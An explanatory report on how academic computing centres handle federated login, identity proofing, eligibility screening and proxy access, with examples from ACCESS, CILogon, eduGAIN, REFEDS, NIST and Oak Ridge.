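# Federated identity, account sharing and proxy access in academic computing

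## How a researcher gets an account on a shared cluster

Federated identity lets one organisation accept logins that another performs. In academic computing, it lets a researcher reach a distant supercomputer with their own university's username and password. The university, acting as the identity provider, checks the password and vouches for the user, so the computing centre never sees the password. This is now common. InCommon, the federation through which American universities accept one another's logins, puts its network at more than 600 US institutions and over 6,000 worldwide. But logging in is only the first step towards a finished computation, and at several points along the way the person doing the work, or the person who wants it done, may be someone the centre has never considered.

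### Clusters, allocations and the people in charge

A cluster is a group of computers, or nodes, connected by a fast network so they can work on one problem together. Users connect over the internet, write a short script that specifies the program to run and the number of processors and hours it needs, and submit this "job" to a scheduler, which is software that queues jobs from hundreds of people and starts each one when enough nodes are free. Each job runs under a user's account name, and the scheduler charges the time to a project.

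Many universities run a cluster for their own staff and students. Larger machines are at national laboratories, such as Argonne near Chicago, or at university centres that serve a whole country, such as the Texas Advanced Computing Center (TACC) or the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing (BriCS) in England. In the United States, the National Science Foundation (NSF) funds a programme, ACCESS, that handles applications for time on machines at many centres. The centres, which ACCESS calls resource providers, own and run the machines.

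An allocation is a grant of computing time to a project. It goes to one researcher, the principal investigator (PI), who is responsible for everyone who uses it. At TACC, a PI can lose the allocation immediately if its users break the rules. ACCESS accepts any US-based researcher at graduate-student level or above as a PI if they have an eligible employer or university. Graduate students may lead the two smaller kinds of project with an adviser's support. Undergraduates may join a project but not lead one, and retired or self-employed scholars may do neither.

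The PI also decides who else gets an account. At NLR, a US energy laboratory, *Allocation and User Account Policies* lets the PI or a project lead add and remove users while the project is active. The Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *Addendum to Argonne National Laboratory's Information Technology Access Agreement* (2026) likewise has the PI or a delegate approve accounts, including "foreign national approvals". (Argonne calls the delegate a "proxy", which is unrelated to proxy access as defined below.) In Britain, BriCS's *Managing awards and projects* is stricter, allowing only the project lead to add people and not letting them pass the job to a deputy. With each invitation, the lead confirms that they have done "the required due diligence" on the person and accept responsibility for what that person does.

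Governments care who uses these machines because remote access provides much of what an exported machine would. The United States restricts foreign sales of advanced processors, which are used in weapons research and to train AI systems. The National University of Defense Technology, a Chinese military university, is under US export restrictions. In 2025 the chip-design firm Cadence pleaded guilty to selling software and hardware to front companies tied to the university, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmaker worries NSF program loophole enables Chinese institutions to access US-backed computing* (2026). An academic account could give the university computing power without a sale that customs officers could stop. In January 2026 the House Select Committee on China (2026) wrote to NSF that the university was among the institutions with approved ACCESS accounts. NSF then found a number of ineligible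 users and closed their accounts at once, as the committee reported that May in *Select Committee Supports NSF Reforms to Protect U.S. Supercomputing* (2026). Governments are also concerned about how public money is used. NSF now intends to bar its funds from supporting collaborations with entities on 12 US restricted-party lists, which name organisations and people with whom dealings are limited. Ohio State University told its researchers to expect the ban in fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026.

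### Four questions

Arguments about access to clusters often go wrong because people treat several checks as one. There are four separate things that a centre might want to know:

1. Does this person control the account? Checking this is authentication. A password and a code from a phone settle it, and they settle nothing more: a friend who holds both will pass.
2. Who is the person? Checking this is identity proofing. Somebody compares a claimed name with evidence, usually a passport or similar document, and ties the account to a particular human being.
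3. May this person use the machine? Eligibility screening compares a citizenship, employer, location or name with a set of rules. It works on whatever is in the record, so a perfect screening of a false record gives a wrong result.
4. Who benefits from the job? This check has no settled name, and few centres have a procedure for it.

The last question, about who benefits, is too broad. ACCESS supports only work that its users intend to publish, so anyone who reads the paper eventually benefits. The more useful questions are who set the task and who receives the output before publication.

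*Digital Identity Guidelines*, the US government's technical standard by Temoshok, Choong and colleagues, treats identity proofing, authentication and federation as distinct subjects. In practice, different organisations may handle different parts of the process, and some parts may be handled by nobody. The Open Science Grid Consortium, which pools computing from more than 70 institutions, is a clear example. According to InCommon, the consortium left authentication to its members' home universities and kept only authorisation, the decision about what each person may use. Members without a suitable university login can use an account from Google, Microsoft, GitHub or ORCID, a registry of researchers. This is a sensible division of labour for a volunteer body with no help desk, but the volunteers who grant access do not themselves know whether a given member is who they claim to be, and possibly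 nobody does.

### One project, from application to first job

Suppose Hale, a chemistry professor at a US state university, wins an NSF grant to model battery materials. Hale works with Priya, a doctoral student; Sam, an undergraduate; and Lindqvist, a collaborator at a university in Sweden. The people are fictional, but the rules are those of ACCESS.

Each of them first needs a personal ACCESS ID. Hale, Priya and Sam pick their university from a menu and log in on its page. The menu comes from CILogon, an identity broker that connects many universities to many research sites. The university checks the password, and according to ACCESS's *Frequently Asked Questions*, ACCESS relies on the university's own second factor. If Lindqvist's university is missing from the menu, Lindqvist can instead enter the registration details, choose a password and set up a phone app as the second factor. Everyone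 finishes by entering a code sent by email.

The university handles authentication for three of them, and ACCESS perhaps does for the fourth. Identity proofing is harder to find, since neither route, as ACCESS describes it, has a step where someone looks at a document. The account is tied to a person mostly by the email address, which since September 2025 must match the user's institution. ACCESS's *Important update* (2025) introduced this rule along with a ban on Gmail and similar addresses. The address is decent evidence that a university once gave Lindqvist a mailbox, but ACCESS relies on the university to have checked a passport first.

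Hale now applies for a medium-small project, which ACCESS calls Discover. The application consists of a one-page description, a CV and some details, including the supporting grant. A decision usually comes within two weeks. Reviewers ask whether the methods suit the problem, whether the plan needs this much computing and whether the chosen machines fit. They do not judge the scientific merit again, because NSF's reviewers already have. The smallest kind of project would have needed only an abstract. Scrutiny increases with the amount of computing, and nearly all of it concerns the research.

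The award initially provides credits up to half of the project's limit. Hale exchanges them for hours on a particular machine. The resource provider that owns the machine may approve, change or refuse the exchange, depending on whether the work suits the machine and whether there is room.

Then Hale adds the team. At the Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center (PSC), the instructions for ACCESS projects amount to opening a tab and entering each person's ACCESS ID. This takes a minute but matters more than any other step in the process. Under ACCESS's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025), PIs must vet everyone they add and make sure that no research-security prohibition applies to them. By adding someone, the PI also attests that the ID belongs to the intended person, which is about as close as the process comes to identity proofing. The PI's role is similar to that of an "applicant reference" in the US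 standard, which NIST's *Glossary* defines as a representative who can vouch for an applicant's identity. Hale taught Priya and Sam and can easily vouch for them, but may know Lindqvist only from a paper and video calls.

Lindqvist must also be eligible. ACCESS admits colleagues abroad as long as they have no association with the countries and organisations on several federal lists, and Hale is responsible for Lindqvist's eligibility too. According to the executive council's minutes in ACCESS's *2026-02-24* (2026), NSF also wanted PIs to name their international users, justify including them and attest to their eligibility, and wanted ACCESS to verify the answers before approving a project. In July the council was aiming to launch its new process for international users at the end of that month, according to the minutes in ACCESS's *2026-07-21* (2026). The resource provider should then check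 Lindqvist again, because the council agreed in February that providers must do their own vetting and not assume that ACCESS has cleared anyone.

Hale, ACCESS and the provider may therefore all screen Lindqvist. This makes it more likely that one of them will catch a list entry another missed, but it doesn't help if the record is wrong about who Lindqvist is, because all three start from the same name and email address.

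On BriCS's machine, Isambard, Lindqvist's invitation would have gone through only if the Swedish university's email domain was on an approved list. The allocating body draws up that list from the people named in the original application. For projects under the NAIRR pilot, a US programme that gives researchers computing for AI, PSC also requires new users to file a form attesting to their own eligibility.

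Finally the provider opens the accounts. Priya logs in and submits a job, which starts a few hours later. The scheduler has an account name, a project to charge, and the number of nodes and hours requested. Nobody asks then whose idea the calculation was or who will get the results.

ACCESS asks a version of this question about the project, but not about each job. Its policy requires the PI to have a substantive role and says that "the PI may not simply serve as a proxy for a foreign researcher." Users may run only work that fits the approved project. Hale must file a progress report of up to three pages to get the second half of the credits, and a final report when the project ends. A reader of those reports might notice if the battery project had turned into something else. But Hale writes them, and fifty hours that Priya ran for a friend would not stand out in the total.

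### Three practices, one test

The ways someone other than the vetted person can end up using a cluster can be classified fairly well by who is at the keyboard and who the work is for.

| Practice | At the keyboard | For whom |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use | The account holder | The approved project |
| Account sharing | Someone other than the account holder | Anyone, including the approved project |
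| Student or visitor account used for others | Usually the student or visitor | Someone outside the course, visit or project that justified the account |
| Proxy access | An approved user | Someone who has no approval |

If Priya leaves a session open and Sam uses it to rerun a calculation for Hale's project, they are sharing an account, even though ACCESS has approved them both and the work is legitimate. Centres forbid this. Argonne allows neither group accounts nor the sharing of passcode tokens, and USC CARC's *Project and Allocation Setup*, the rules for a campus cluster in Los Angeles, requires the students and staff who work for a PI to have their own accounts. Once people share an account, the centre can no longer tell from its logs who did what, and it answers each of the other three questions about the wrong person.

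If Sam, while still enrolled, uses Sam's own login to run simulations for a cousin's company, this would be proxy access under the test alone. If Sam gave the cousin the password, it would be account sharing. Student and visitor accounts still deserve separate treatment because the weak point comes earlier, when the institution grants an account on the basis of one term's enrolment or a short visit. It may know little about the holder and have little reason to monitor how the account is used.

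Proxy access leaves the least trace. For example, a colleague of Lindqvist's who has no ACCESS ID might email Priya some input files, and Priya might run them and send back the output. Priya controls the account, is the person on record and is eligible, so all the centre's checks pass. If the colleague is a co-author and the calculation belongs to the plan that ACCESS approved, this is how a good deal of science gets done, and it may fully satisfy the rule about the PI's substantive role. But if the colleague works for an organisation on a restricted-party list, this is what the screening is meant to prevent, even though the job looks the same on the cluster.

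## What a federated login tells the cluster, and what it omits

With federated login, much of what a centre knows about Priya or Lindqvist comes in one short message from the home university. The message shows that somebody has just logged in to a particular account there. It usually includes a name and an email address, and sometimes a role such as "student". It normally omits citizenship, although much of the screening depends on it.

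### One login, step by step

MIT Lincoln Laboratory runs a cluster called TX-E1 for the five universities that founded a shared computing centre in Massachusetts, and for their outside collaborators. Its web portal is itself a member of InCommon, so a login there shows the mechanism with nothing in between. Prout, Arcand and colleagues (2019), in *Securing HPC using Federated Authentication*, describe how it works. The portal uses SAML (Security Assertion Markup Language), the older of two common standards for passing login information between organisations. For a user like Priya, the sequence would be:

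1. Priya opens the portal and picks a university from a list.
2. The portal prepares a login request, signs it and redirects Priya's browser to the university's login page, with the request attached.
3. The university's server checks that the request comes from a service it recognises. It then asks Priya for a password and perhaps a second factor.
4. If the login succeeds, the server writes a statement about the user, signs it and sends it back through the browser.
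5. The portal checks the signature on the statement.
6. The portal takes an identifier from the statement and looks for a local account that matches. If there is one, Priya is in.

The security of the arrangement depends on step 5. A signer creates a digital signature with a private key that no one else holds, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. The portal therefore needs the right public key for every university on its list. Anyone who could replace one with a false key could log in as any member of that university.

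InCommon distributes public keys so that its hundreds of members don't have to exchange them in pairs. Each member sends InCommon its metadata, a file that holds the member's name, web addresses and public keys. InCommon combines the files, signs the collection with its own key and publishes updates on a schedule. The cluster's administrator installs InCommon's public key once, by hand, and software fetches the published metadata. When a user logs in, a valid signature on the university's statement shows that it came from the server InCommon lists for that university and that nobody altered it on the way. The accuracy of the statement depends on the university's own records.

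Step 6 sometimes required manual work. It was easy for MIT's own users, whose identifier always matched their email address, but many partner universities used something else, often a random string that the cluster's staff could not have guessed. The quickest solution was to ask each new user to attempt a login, which would fail. A staff member with special privileges then read the error log, worked out who had made the attempt and copied the identifier into that person's account. By 2019, 93% of the cluster's active users, excluding temporary classroom accounts, had enrolled for federated login.

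The procedure is reasonable, but one staff member decides once which person an identifier belongs to, and every later login relies on that decision.

### What the university sends

Each university decides what goes into the statement. The MIT team found early on that many universities, concerned for their users' privacy, ignored the portal's request for particular attributes and returned none. The staff could tell that a valid member of the university had logged in, but not which one.

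The usual remedy is a standard bundle of attributes. REFEDS, a group through which national academic federations agree on common rules, maintains the definition in REFEDS's *Research and Scholarship Entity Category* (2014). A website or cluster that supports research applies to its federation to join the category, and the federation checks that it qualifies. Universities that support the category then send the same few items to every service in it, without an administrator having to approve each one. Priya's university might send something like this (the values are invented):

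| Attribute | Priya's value | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| eduPersonPrincipalName | pnair@example.edu | Which account logged in. It points to the same person next year only if the university never reuses the name |
| eduPersonTargetedID | A long string of random-looking characters | That this is the same account as last time, since a university may never reassign the string. A university must add it if its usernames can pass to somebody else |
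| displayName | Priya Nair | The name the university gives for the account holder |
| mail | priya.nair@example.edu | An address the university associates with Priya |
| eduPersonScopedAffiliation | student@example.edu, member@example.edu | That the university counts Priya as a student. This item is optional |

The identifiers are the most dependable part of a federated login. A cluster can use them to recognise a returning account, which is what authentication requires, but not to determine who Priya is.

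Switch (2026), which runs the Swiss academic federation, warns that home organisations cannot guarantee a user's email address, because people change private mailboxes without telling the organisation. The name is only as reliable as the university's process for recording names, which the next section covers.

Affiliation would be the most useful item for screening eligibility, but it covers only the university that sent it. If Lindqvist also holds a post at a second institution, a login through the Swedish university will not show it. "Student" is also a broad category that may include both a doctoral student in Hale's group and somebody enrolled in one evening course.

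A cluster doesn't always receive even this small bundle. A university that supports the category has to release the items only for "a significant subset" of its users. In 2019 only about a third of the universities and other identity providers in InCommon supported it. The MIT staff wrote to each of the others when its first user applied. This never took more than a few days, and every university they dealt with turned on release for all its users at once. REFEDS has since defined three more categories, for personalised, pseudonymous and anonymous access. InCommon's draft guide to them (2024) lists the attributes they require: identifiers, name, email address, home organisation, affiliation, and an assurance value that grades how well the university checked the person's identity.

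### Citizenship

None of these categories includes citizenship, because REFEDS intended the Research and Scholarship bundle as a privacy baseline. It describes the items as so basic that cutting the list further would bring no particular benefit, and it asks services to keep to them. A service may ask universities for more, but it would have to negotiate with many of them separately. The bundle also omits date of birth, which would help a centre distinguish two people with the same name when one of them is on a restricted-party list.

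SCHAC, the Schema for Academia, is a set of common names for data about people in universities. Work on it started in 2005, and REFEDS's *SCHAC* (2022) is a recent version. Its attribute schacCountryOfCitizenship holds a two-letter country code for each of a person's citizenships, and other attributes hold place of birth and country of residence. The official description of the citizenship attribute is "the (claimed) countries of citizenship". A university can correctly fill it in with whatever the person reported, and the definition doesn't require anyone to have seen a passport. If a dual national mentioned only one citizenship, the record would still be valid.

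At least one federation has adopted the attribute. Switch added it to the Swiss specification in August 2022 and made it available through OpenID Connect, the newer of the two login standards, in June 2026. Swiss universities and services now have an agreed way to exchange citizenship information, but the specification doesn't show whether any of them do. Since 2010 it has not recorded which organisations implement which attributes, because the federation keeps that information elsewhere. Switch's *SCHAC country of citizenship* lists the attribute under "other". The specification also covers exchange only within Switzerland, so by default it does not help a cluster in Illinois or Bristol.

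Sending citizenship with a login would take decisions by both the university and the cluster. Switch lets each home organisation set its own release policy. For one group of international attributes, its suggested default is to send required attributes to any service in the federation, but merely desired ones only to services in the same organisation. Under a default like that, a cluster would have to declare citizenship a requirement, and the university would have to hold the data in the directory its login server uses. Federations do make room for sensitive data when they see a need. For example, Sunet, which runs Sweden's academic network, lists the personal identity number among its attributes. Universities often know the citizenship of foreign staff and students from visa paperwork, but the information stays in the personnel or admissions office, so a centre that wants it has to ask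 the user or the PI.

### Brokers: CILogon and MyAccessID

MIT's portal connects to universities directly. ACCESS and many other services use an identity broker, which acts as a service when it receives a statement from the university and as the identity provider when it sends one to the cluster. The cluster then has to connect to one broker instead of several thousand universities.

The second leg generally uses OpenID Connect (OIDC), which does much the same job as SAML in a different format. SAML's attributes are called claims in OIDC, as SURF's *OpenID Connect Claims and SAML attributes* explains for the Dutch broker, SURFconext. The cluster registers with the broker beforehand and receives a secret. After a user logs in, the browser brings back only a short-lived code. The cluster's server sends the code and the secret to the broker and gets the claims in return.

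CILogon, the broker behind the ACCESS login page, takes the user's name, email address and identifier from the university's SAML statement and reissues them as OIDC claims. It can also pass on the user's affiliation, the university's name and a marker that the user logged in with a second factor. But the only claims CILogon guarantees are its own name and its permanent number for the user. Everything else depends on the university. Some universities outside the Research and Scholarship category send very little. Others send full details for professors and less for students or visiting researchers, or withhold the data of students who have opted out under US privacy law. CILogon advises clusters to prepare for missing items, for instance by prompting the user, in which case the cluster records what the user typed.

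CILogon can also hold outdated information about a user, because it keeps the attributes it receives unless the user asks for their deletion. A new value replaces an old one, but an empty value doesn't. If a university sent "student" for somebody in 2024 and now sends no affiliation, "student" stays in the database. It is not clear how often a stale value reaches a cluster, though CILogon warns that deleting one may affect third parties that rely on it.

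CILogon also accepts logins from outside the universities, including Google's. Its sample output for a Google user has a name, a Gmail address and some identifiers, but no university. People without a university login can use their ACCESS password at other InCommon sites, since ACCESS is also an identity provider. ACCESS sends those sites identifiers, a name and an assurance value, and its published list of these attributes includes no affiliation. If Lindqvist registered with a password, the statement would not include the Swedish university.

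MyAccessID is the European counterpart to CILogon. GÉANT, the organisation that links Europe's research networks, runs it as the identity layer for the EuroHPC Federation Platform, through which researchers reach the European Union's jointly funded supercomputers. GÉANT promises that connected services will always receive a permanent identifier, a full name, an email address, a username and an assurance value, which is more than CILogon promises. But users enter the name and email address themselves at registration, and MyAccessID makes them verify only the email address.

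CILogon may not provide a name, but any name it does provide normally comes from the university. MyAccessID always provides a name, which the user supplied. For a centre that screens names against a list, a missing name is probably safer than a user-supplied one, because somebody has to deal with the gap.

MyAccessID handles affiliation more carefully. A user can become "faculty" or "member" of an organisation only if the university reports that role in a federated login or a designated person at the organisation assigns it by hand. Anyone who shows they control an email address at the organisation can get the weaker label "affiliate". Users must renew these labels every 12 months. GÉANT's *Attributes Requested From IdPs in eduGAIN* requires universities to send affiliation because many of the connected services use it to decide on access. Yet the list of what services will receive marks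 both affiliation and home organisation as optional, presumably because some universities don't send them. The list has no citizenship claim. GÉANT's *MyAccessID* mentions identity verification as an option still in pilot.

### From the browser to the command line

Everything described so far happens in a web browser. Most cluster users also work at a command line through SSH (Secure Shell), a program for running commands on a remote machine. SSH has no step at which a university's login page can appear, but centres have found several ways round this.

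MIT used SSH keys for access to its cluster. The user creates a pair of files, keeps the private one and gives the public one to the cluster, which then admits anyone who can prove they have the private file. Users once had to email their public keys to the support team, but later they could log in through their university and paste the key into a web page. MyAccessID does something similar for many clusters. Users upload a public key to their profile, and MyAccessID passes it on with their name and email address.

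The university is involved only when the user installs an SSH key, and later sessions depend on the key alone. Prout and colleagues say one advantage of federation is that an account ends automatically when its holder leaves the home organisation. This is true of web logins, but it may not hold for a key installed a year earlier unless the centre also removes the key.

CILogon's device flow, as Koranda (2026) calls it in *CILogon*, lets users log in through their university for SSH access. The terminal displays a short code. The user opens a web page on a laptop or phone, enters the code and logs in at the university, and the SSH session starts. Other centres issue a temporary SSH certificate after a web login, a method covered in a later section.

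Some users no longer need SSH. The MIT portal can open a Jupyter notebook (a web page for running code) that includes a terminal window, and demand for SSH there has fallen. The University of Missouri plans to use CILogon and a browser-based system for a cluster with about 5,000 users, partly so that outside collaborators can get in without full university accounts. The collaborators would sign themselves up, and someone at Missouri would approve each one.

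### Where the list of universities comes from

The menu in step 1 comes from the metadata. InCommon's collection already holds the name and login address of every member, so software can turn it directly into a list. eduGAIN extends this across borders by automatically fetching each national federation's metadata file and redistributing the contents. Some federations are tiny; North Macedonia's had four identity providers in October 2025, by eduGAIN's count.

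eduGAIN began as a European research activity in 2004 and went into service in April 2011. Vaghetti's *eduGAIN Update* (2025) gives 83 federations, 6,184 identity providers and 3,898 service providers in December 2025. GÉANT's *eduGAIN*, written for the service's 15th year, gives 84 federations. InCommon is a large part of eduGAIN, mainly through its services. GÉANT's *eduGAIN report 20251006* (2025) lists 2,433 InCommon entries, of which 1,853 are services, leaving about 580 identity providers.

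CILogon builds its login menu from InCommon's published metadata, which covers InCommon's own members and those it imports from eduGAIN. A university may be missing because its federation doesn't share it, because it asked to stay off such menus, or because InCommon dropped it after a policy check during the import. Very rarely, CILogon blocks one. Otherwise, a university appears by default, and nobody at the cluster has to select it.

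New identity providers join eduGAIN constantly. In one fortnight, its *Membership news from last 18 months* listed 17 from 12 federations. The first on the list was the China National Academy of Educational Sciences, which joined through CARSI, the Chinese academic federation. If such an entry passes InCommon's import, the academy's name can appear on an American login page although no one there has ever applied to use an American computer.

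A name on the menu therefore means that the institution's members can authenticate. Most will get no further than step 6, where the portal finds no account for them. CILogon supports more than 5,000 identity providers in InCommon and eduGAIN, but Koranda reports over 60,000 active users from a little over 800 organisations. On those numbers, more than four in five institutions on the menu have no active user at any CILogon service, let alone at a particular cluster. A university's listing on a login page would be poor evidence for a claim like the House Select Committee's, that a given Chinese university has approved accounts.

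CILogon lets a cluster request a restricted menu, and paying subscribers can have a custom one. But removing a university from the menu removes only one way of logging in, so a shorter menu shouldn't be treated as a screening measure either. On ACCESS, for instance, Lindqvist could still register with a password.

### What NERSC weighed

The National Energy Research Scientific Computing Center (NERSC), a US Department of Energy facility in Berkeley with more than 8,000 users, compared federated login with its own local accounts before making the change. *LBNL Superfacility Project Report* (Bard, Snavely and colleagues, 2022) describes the result. Federated login would spare scientists who collect data at a telescope or an X-ray source and analyse it at NERSC from managing separate accounts and passwords for each place. But it would also make NERSC depend on extra technology and on other organisations'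 security practices, which it could not inspect.

NERSC decided that the risk was acceptable if it limited whom it trusted. It would accept logins from Department of Energy sites and from InCommon members. Members outside the department also had to follow Sirtfi, a set of good practices for security and for handling incidents across organisations, and be able to signal in a standard way that a user had logged in with more than one factor. If a login lacks that signal, NERSC also asks for a code from its own system.

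If a centre applied NERSC's rule to all of eduGAIN, the Sirtfi requirement alone would exclude more than three-quarters of the identity providers. According to GÉANT, only 1,399 of the 6,194 (22.6%) declared support for Sirtfi in October 2025. Checking the second factor in advance would also be hard, since CILogon says there is no list of the identity providers that support the standard.

NERSC began its federated login scheme with staff of its parent laboratory, Lawrence Berkeley. More than 300 people signed up in the first six weeks, with little extra work for the help desk, and NERSC planned to extend the scheme to hundreds of other institutions.

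Both conditions protect accounts from intruders, and neither concerns the account holder's identity. NERSC could leave identity out of its conditions because users link a university login to a NERSC account they already have. The federated login replaces the password, and any vetting NERSC did when it opened the account still applies. Prout and colleagues, by contrast, listed identity verification and password resets among the chores that federation could almost entirely remove. A cluster that takes this second approach relies on the home university to verify who the person is.

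## How well the home institution knows the person

Before Priya Nair could log in anywhere, someone at the university had to decide that the person collecting the account was really her. That may have been a clerk in admissions, at the ID card desk or in the hiring office, perhaps five years ago. A cluster that accepts her university login relies on that decision.

Identity proofing has three parts. The applicant offers evidence, usually an official document. Somebody validates it by checking that the document is genuine and that the person it describes exists. Then somebody verifies that the applicant is that person, most often by comparing a face with a photograph. These checks are useful only if the university then gets the password or token to the same person.

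Universities do very different amounts of this. Two scales describe how much, one from the research federations and one from the US government.

### The REFEDS levels

Version 2.0 of the REFEDS Assurance Framework (REFEDS, 2023) sets out the scale federations use for how well a university knows a user. The university grades each user separately, so Priya might have a high level and Sam a low one, or none.

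| | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | None | A valid document that the country recognises for identification, or a vouch from an approved person | As for medium |
| Is it genuine? | No check | It appears to be | Staff or software check its security features, and a trusted source confirms that the identity exists |
| Is it the applicant's? | The applicant only has to be a real person | It reasonably appears to be | As for medium |
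| Password or token | Sent so that it should reach only the applicant | As for low | Delivered only into the applicant's hands |
| Records | Date and level of the check | Also which details the university checked | Also at least one detail that identifies the person uniquely |

Every level requires the applicant to show control of an email address, phone number or similar contact. The low level requires little more, so it is close to what ACCESS does when somebody registers with a password.

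The trusted source at the high level can be the office that issued the document, or the records of a bank, school or utility company. It can also be a person who vouches for the applicant directly to the university, if the university has already proofed that person at the same level. Hale could do this for Priya. ACCESS relies on PIs to vouch for people in much the same way, but does not check the PI first.

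A fourth value, "local-enterprise", is not ranked with the other three. It means the university trusts its own checks enough to let the user into its critical systems, such as payroll or student records. This is a reasonable signal because the university is risking its own money, but the cluster's operators don't learn what the checks were.

The framework also grades the freshness of an affiliation. A university can promise that labels such as "student" or "faculty" will reflect changes in its records within 31 days, or within one working day. This period begins when an office updates the record, so the university keeps its promise even if the personnel office enters a departure six weeks late. Universities also set their own grace periods, and some let graduates remain students until the end of the next semester. The promise doesn't require anyone to close the account. A fresh affiliation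 therefore gives a cluster's operators a useful but inexact indication of whether Lindqvist still works in Sweden.

### The US government's levels

NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* rate identity proofing, authentication and federation separately, each from 1 to 3, so an account can rate high on one and low on another. For example, someone who enrolled under an invented name can still have strong authentication if they log in with a phishing-resistant security key.

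| Level | Proofing (IAL) | Authentication (AAL) | Federation (FAL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One piece of evidence, with the details checked against a reliable source | One factor, such as a password | A signed statement from the identity provider |
| 2 | More or stronger evidence, and a firmer link between it and the applicant | Two factors | Also an agreement made in advance, and protection against somebody inserting a stolen statement |
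| 3 | Also a supervised session on site with a trained agent | Two factors, including a hardware key that resists phishing | The user also proves directly to the service that they hold a key |

Level 1, the lowest in NIST's *Identity Assurance Level Requirements*, is stricter than the lowest level of the REFEDS scale. It requires a piece of evidence and a government identifier, such as a passport or licence number, and somebody must check both. Level 2 requires either one piece of "superior" evidence, such as a passport with a chip, or two lesser pieces, at least one of them "strong".

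Level 2 also allows several ways to tie the evidence to the applicant. Software can compare faces, a person can do it over live video, or the applicant can return a code sent by post. NIST accepts the posted code because it slows large-scale fraud, but warns that relatives and close associates can intercept it. Universities face the same risk, since the person most likely to borrow an identity may be a flatmate or labmate.

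### How many universities declare a level

Nobody seems to have a worldwide count of assurance levels. A university sends the level with each login and doesn't publish it in its metadata, so nobody can tally it from the public files. GÉANT's *Report on Trust and Identity Services, Enabling Communities and Incubator* (2026) counts 2,125 identity providers, out of 6,202, that supported the Research and Scholarship attributes at the end of 2025, but gives no number for a baseline level of assurance. eduGAIN plans to require a baseline level, but the requirement is listed as "yet to be implemented".

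The closest evidence comes from a 2025 survey of American campuses by Internet2, the universities' network organisation that runs InCommon. It drew about 150 responses, mostly from people in IT and security. Internet2's *Beyond Authentication* (2025) reports that around 90% of respondents used government documents to verify people, but nearly 47% did not store the result in their databases. Only about 32% did, and the rest presumably didn't know. So a university may well have inspected Priya's passport but be unable to tell a cluster, because nobody recorded the check where the login server could find it. REFEDS requires a record even for low, the lowest of its three levels, so many of these campuses would struggle to claim any of them.

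The respondents were volunteers interested in the subject, so universities in general are probably further behind. Many intend to improve. Tracy (2025), in *Solving Research and Education's Identity Proofing Puzzle Together*, reported that among those aiming at a particular standard, about 78% had chosen NIST's level 2 and about 55% had chosen the REFEDS high level.

Tom Barton of Internet2 and Kyle Lewis, a security consultant, formally compared the two targets and told Tracy that both require the same essential checks. The REFEDS version is less prescriptive because it has to work internationally, and some countries have a national register that makes ID cards unnecessary. Each university assesses itself against the REFEDS version, without outside inspection or certification. InCommon's members sign an agreement to meet whatever standard they claim, so a false claim breaks the rules, but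 the agreement doesn't help anyone detect one.

The strongest push comes from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US agency for medical research. InCommon's *A Roadmap to Be NIH Ready* lists three of its policies. PubMed, its database of papers, requires only basic information about the user. The portal for managing grants also requires a second factor. Repositories of sensitive data about human subjects accept a university login only if it meets the REFEDS high level. Campuses have until January 2027 to meet that last requirement, according to *Internet2 Helping Campuses with Identity Proofing* (West and Lewis, 2026).

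### Why a high level leaves citizenship unknown

A university that has verified Priya's identity at the "high" level sends the cluster a short text value containing the word "high". It doesn't send her identity document, the type of document, or anything printed on it.

The university may also have no record of citizenship to send. Barton gives a driver's licence as a typical document for high proofing, and an American licence is good evidence of identity but poor evidence of nationality. The REFEDS rules require the university to keep one or more details that uniquely identify the person, and a licence number would meet that requirement. A passport would show the university one nationality, but the holder might have two.

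Citizenship information collected at hiring can be missing from a university's login system. Every US employer must complete a Form I-9 for each new employee, who states on it whether they are a citizen, a permanent resident or a foreigner with permission to work. The employer then inspects the employee's documents. Internet2's *RAF Implementation Guide* (2021), written for the first version of the REFEDS framework, suggested reusing this check to support a claim of medium identity assurance. A university that did this would have a statement of the employee's citizenship status on file, but its login system would record only "medium". Students who have never worked for the university would have no I-9.

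In April 2025, NIH barred institutions in "countries of concern" from its controlled data, according to its security standards for repositories. The ban applies regardless of a researcher's identity-proofing level.

### Proofing at the centre: Oak Ridge

Some centres do the work themselves. Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, a US Department of Energy site, runs some of the world's largest research computers through its Leadership Computing Facility (OLCF). For accounts that use a security token, its documents describe this sequence:

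1. The PI signs an agreement. OLCF will not process any account for the project until it has the signed copy, according to OLCF's *Documents and Forms*.
2. The researcher files an account request, and the PI approves it. OLCF's *User Account Requests*, archived in 2013, already had this step.
3. The researcher receives a token, a small device that displays a changing six-digit code. It doesn't work yet.
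4. The researcher completes a form with a notary, an official whose job is to confirm the identity of people signing documents. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Notary Token Verification Form* takes the researcher's name, address and employer, and the researcher signs to accept the computing policy.
5. The laboratory activates the token. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Instructions for completing the Notary Token Verification Form* state that the check covers both the applicant's identity and their possession of the token, and that the laboratory keeps a record of the identity documents, which it may later disclose to investigators.
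6. At each login the researcher enters a PIN followed by the code on the token.

The main advantage over a federated login is that one check covers both the person and the device. The laboratory knows when the check happened and holds the evidence, so it can consult its own file if a question comes up in three years. A cluster relying on Priya's university would have to write to the university, with no guarantee of an answer.

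The notary is not a laboratory employee, though, and sees the applicant only once. Nothing in the procedure shows that the same person still has the token a year later. Proofing also doesn't cover everybody. OLCF has "Open" accounts that use a password, and the laboratory requires proofing only "for certain resources". At Oak Ridge, as elsewhere, proofing didn't settle citizenship. In 2013 foreign nationals had to go through a separate request in the laboratory's personnel system.

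Other computing centres, like Oak Ridge, still check users' identities themselves. EUGridPMA, a European group that agrees on rules for trusting identities in research computing, discussed this at a meeting in Karlsruhe in 2025. Staff from a project that had connected cloud providers and supercomputing centres reported that the centres still relied on passports and SSH keys, and that it was "very hard" to move them to federated identities. The network that will process data from the Square Kilometre Array, a giant radio telescope, planned to check passports with outside software before creating accounts.

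### Researchers without a university login

Some researchers have no identity provider (IdP). According to the Karlsruhe notes, users of EISCAT, a radar facility in the far north of Europe, "just do not have an IdP". People at companies, museums and small institutes often lack one too. Centres have several ways to let them in, and each checks something different about the user.

NCSA, the supercomputing centre in Illinois that operates CILogon, also runs an identity provider in InCommon and has a public page where people sign up for an NCSA identity. A federated login from NCSA therefore need not belong to an NCSA employee, and cluster operators who assume that users work for the organisation that issued their login will sometimes be wrong.

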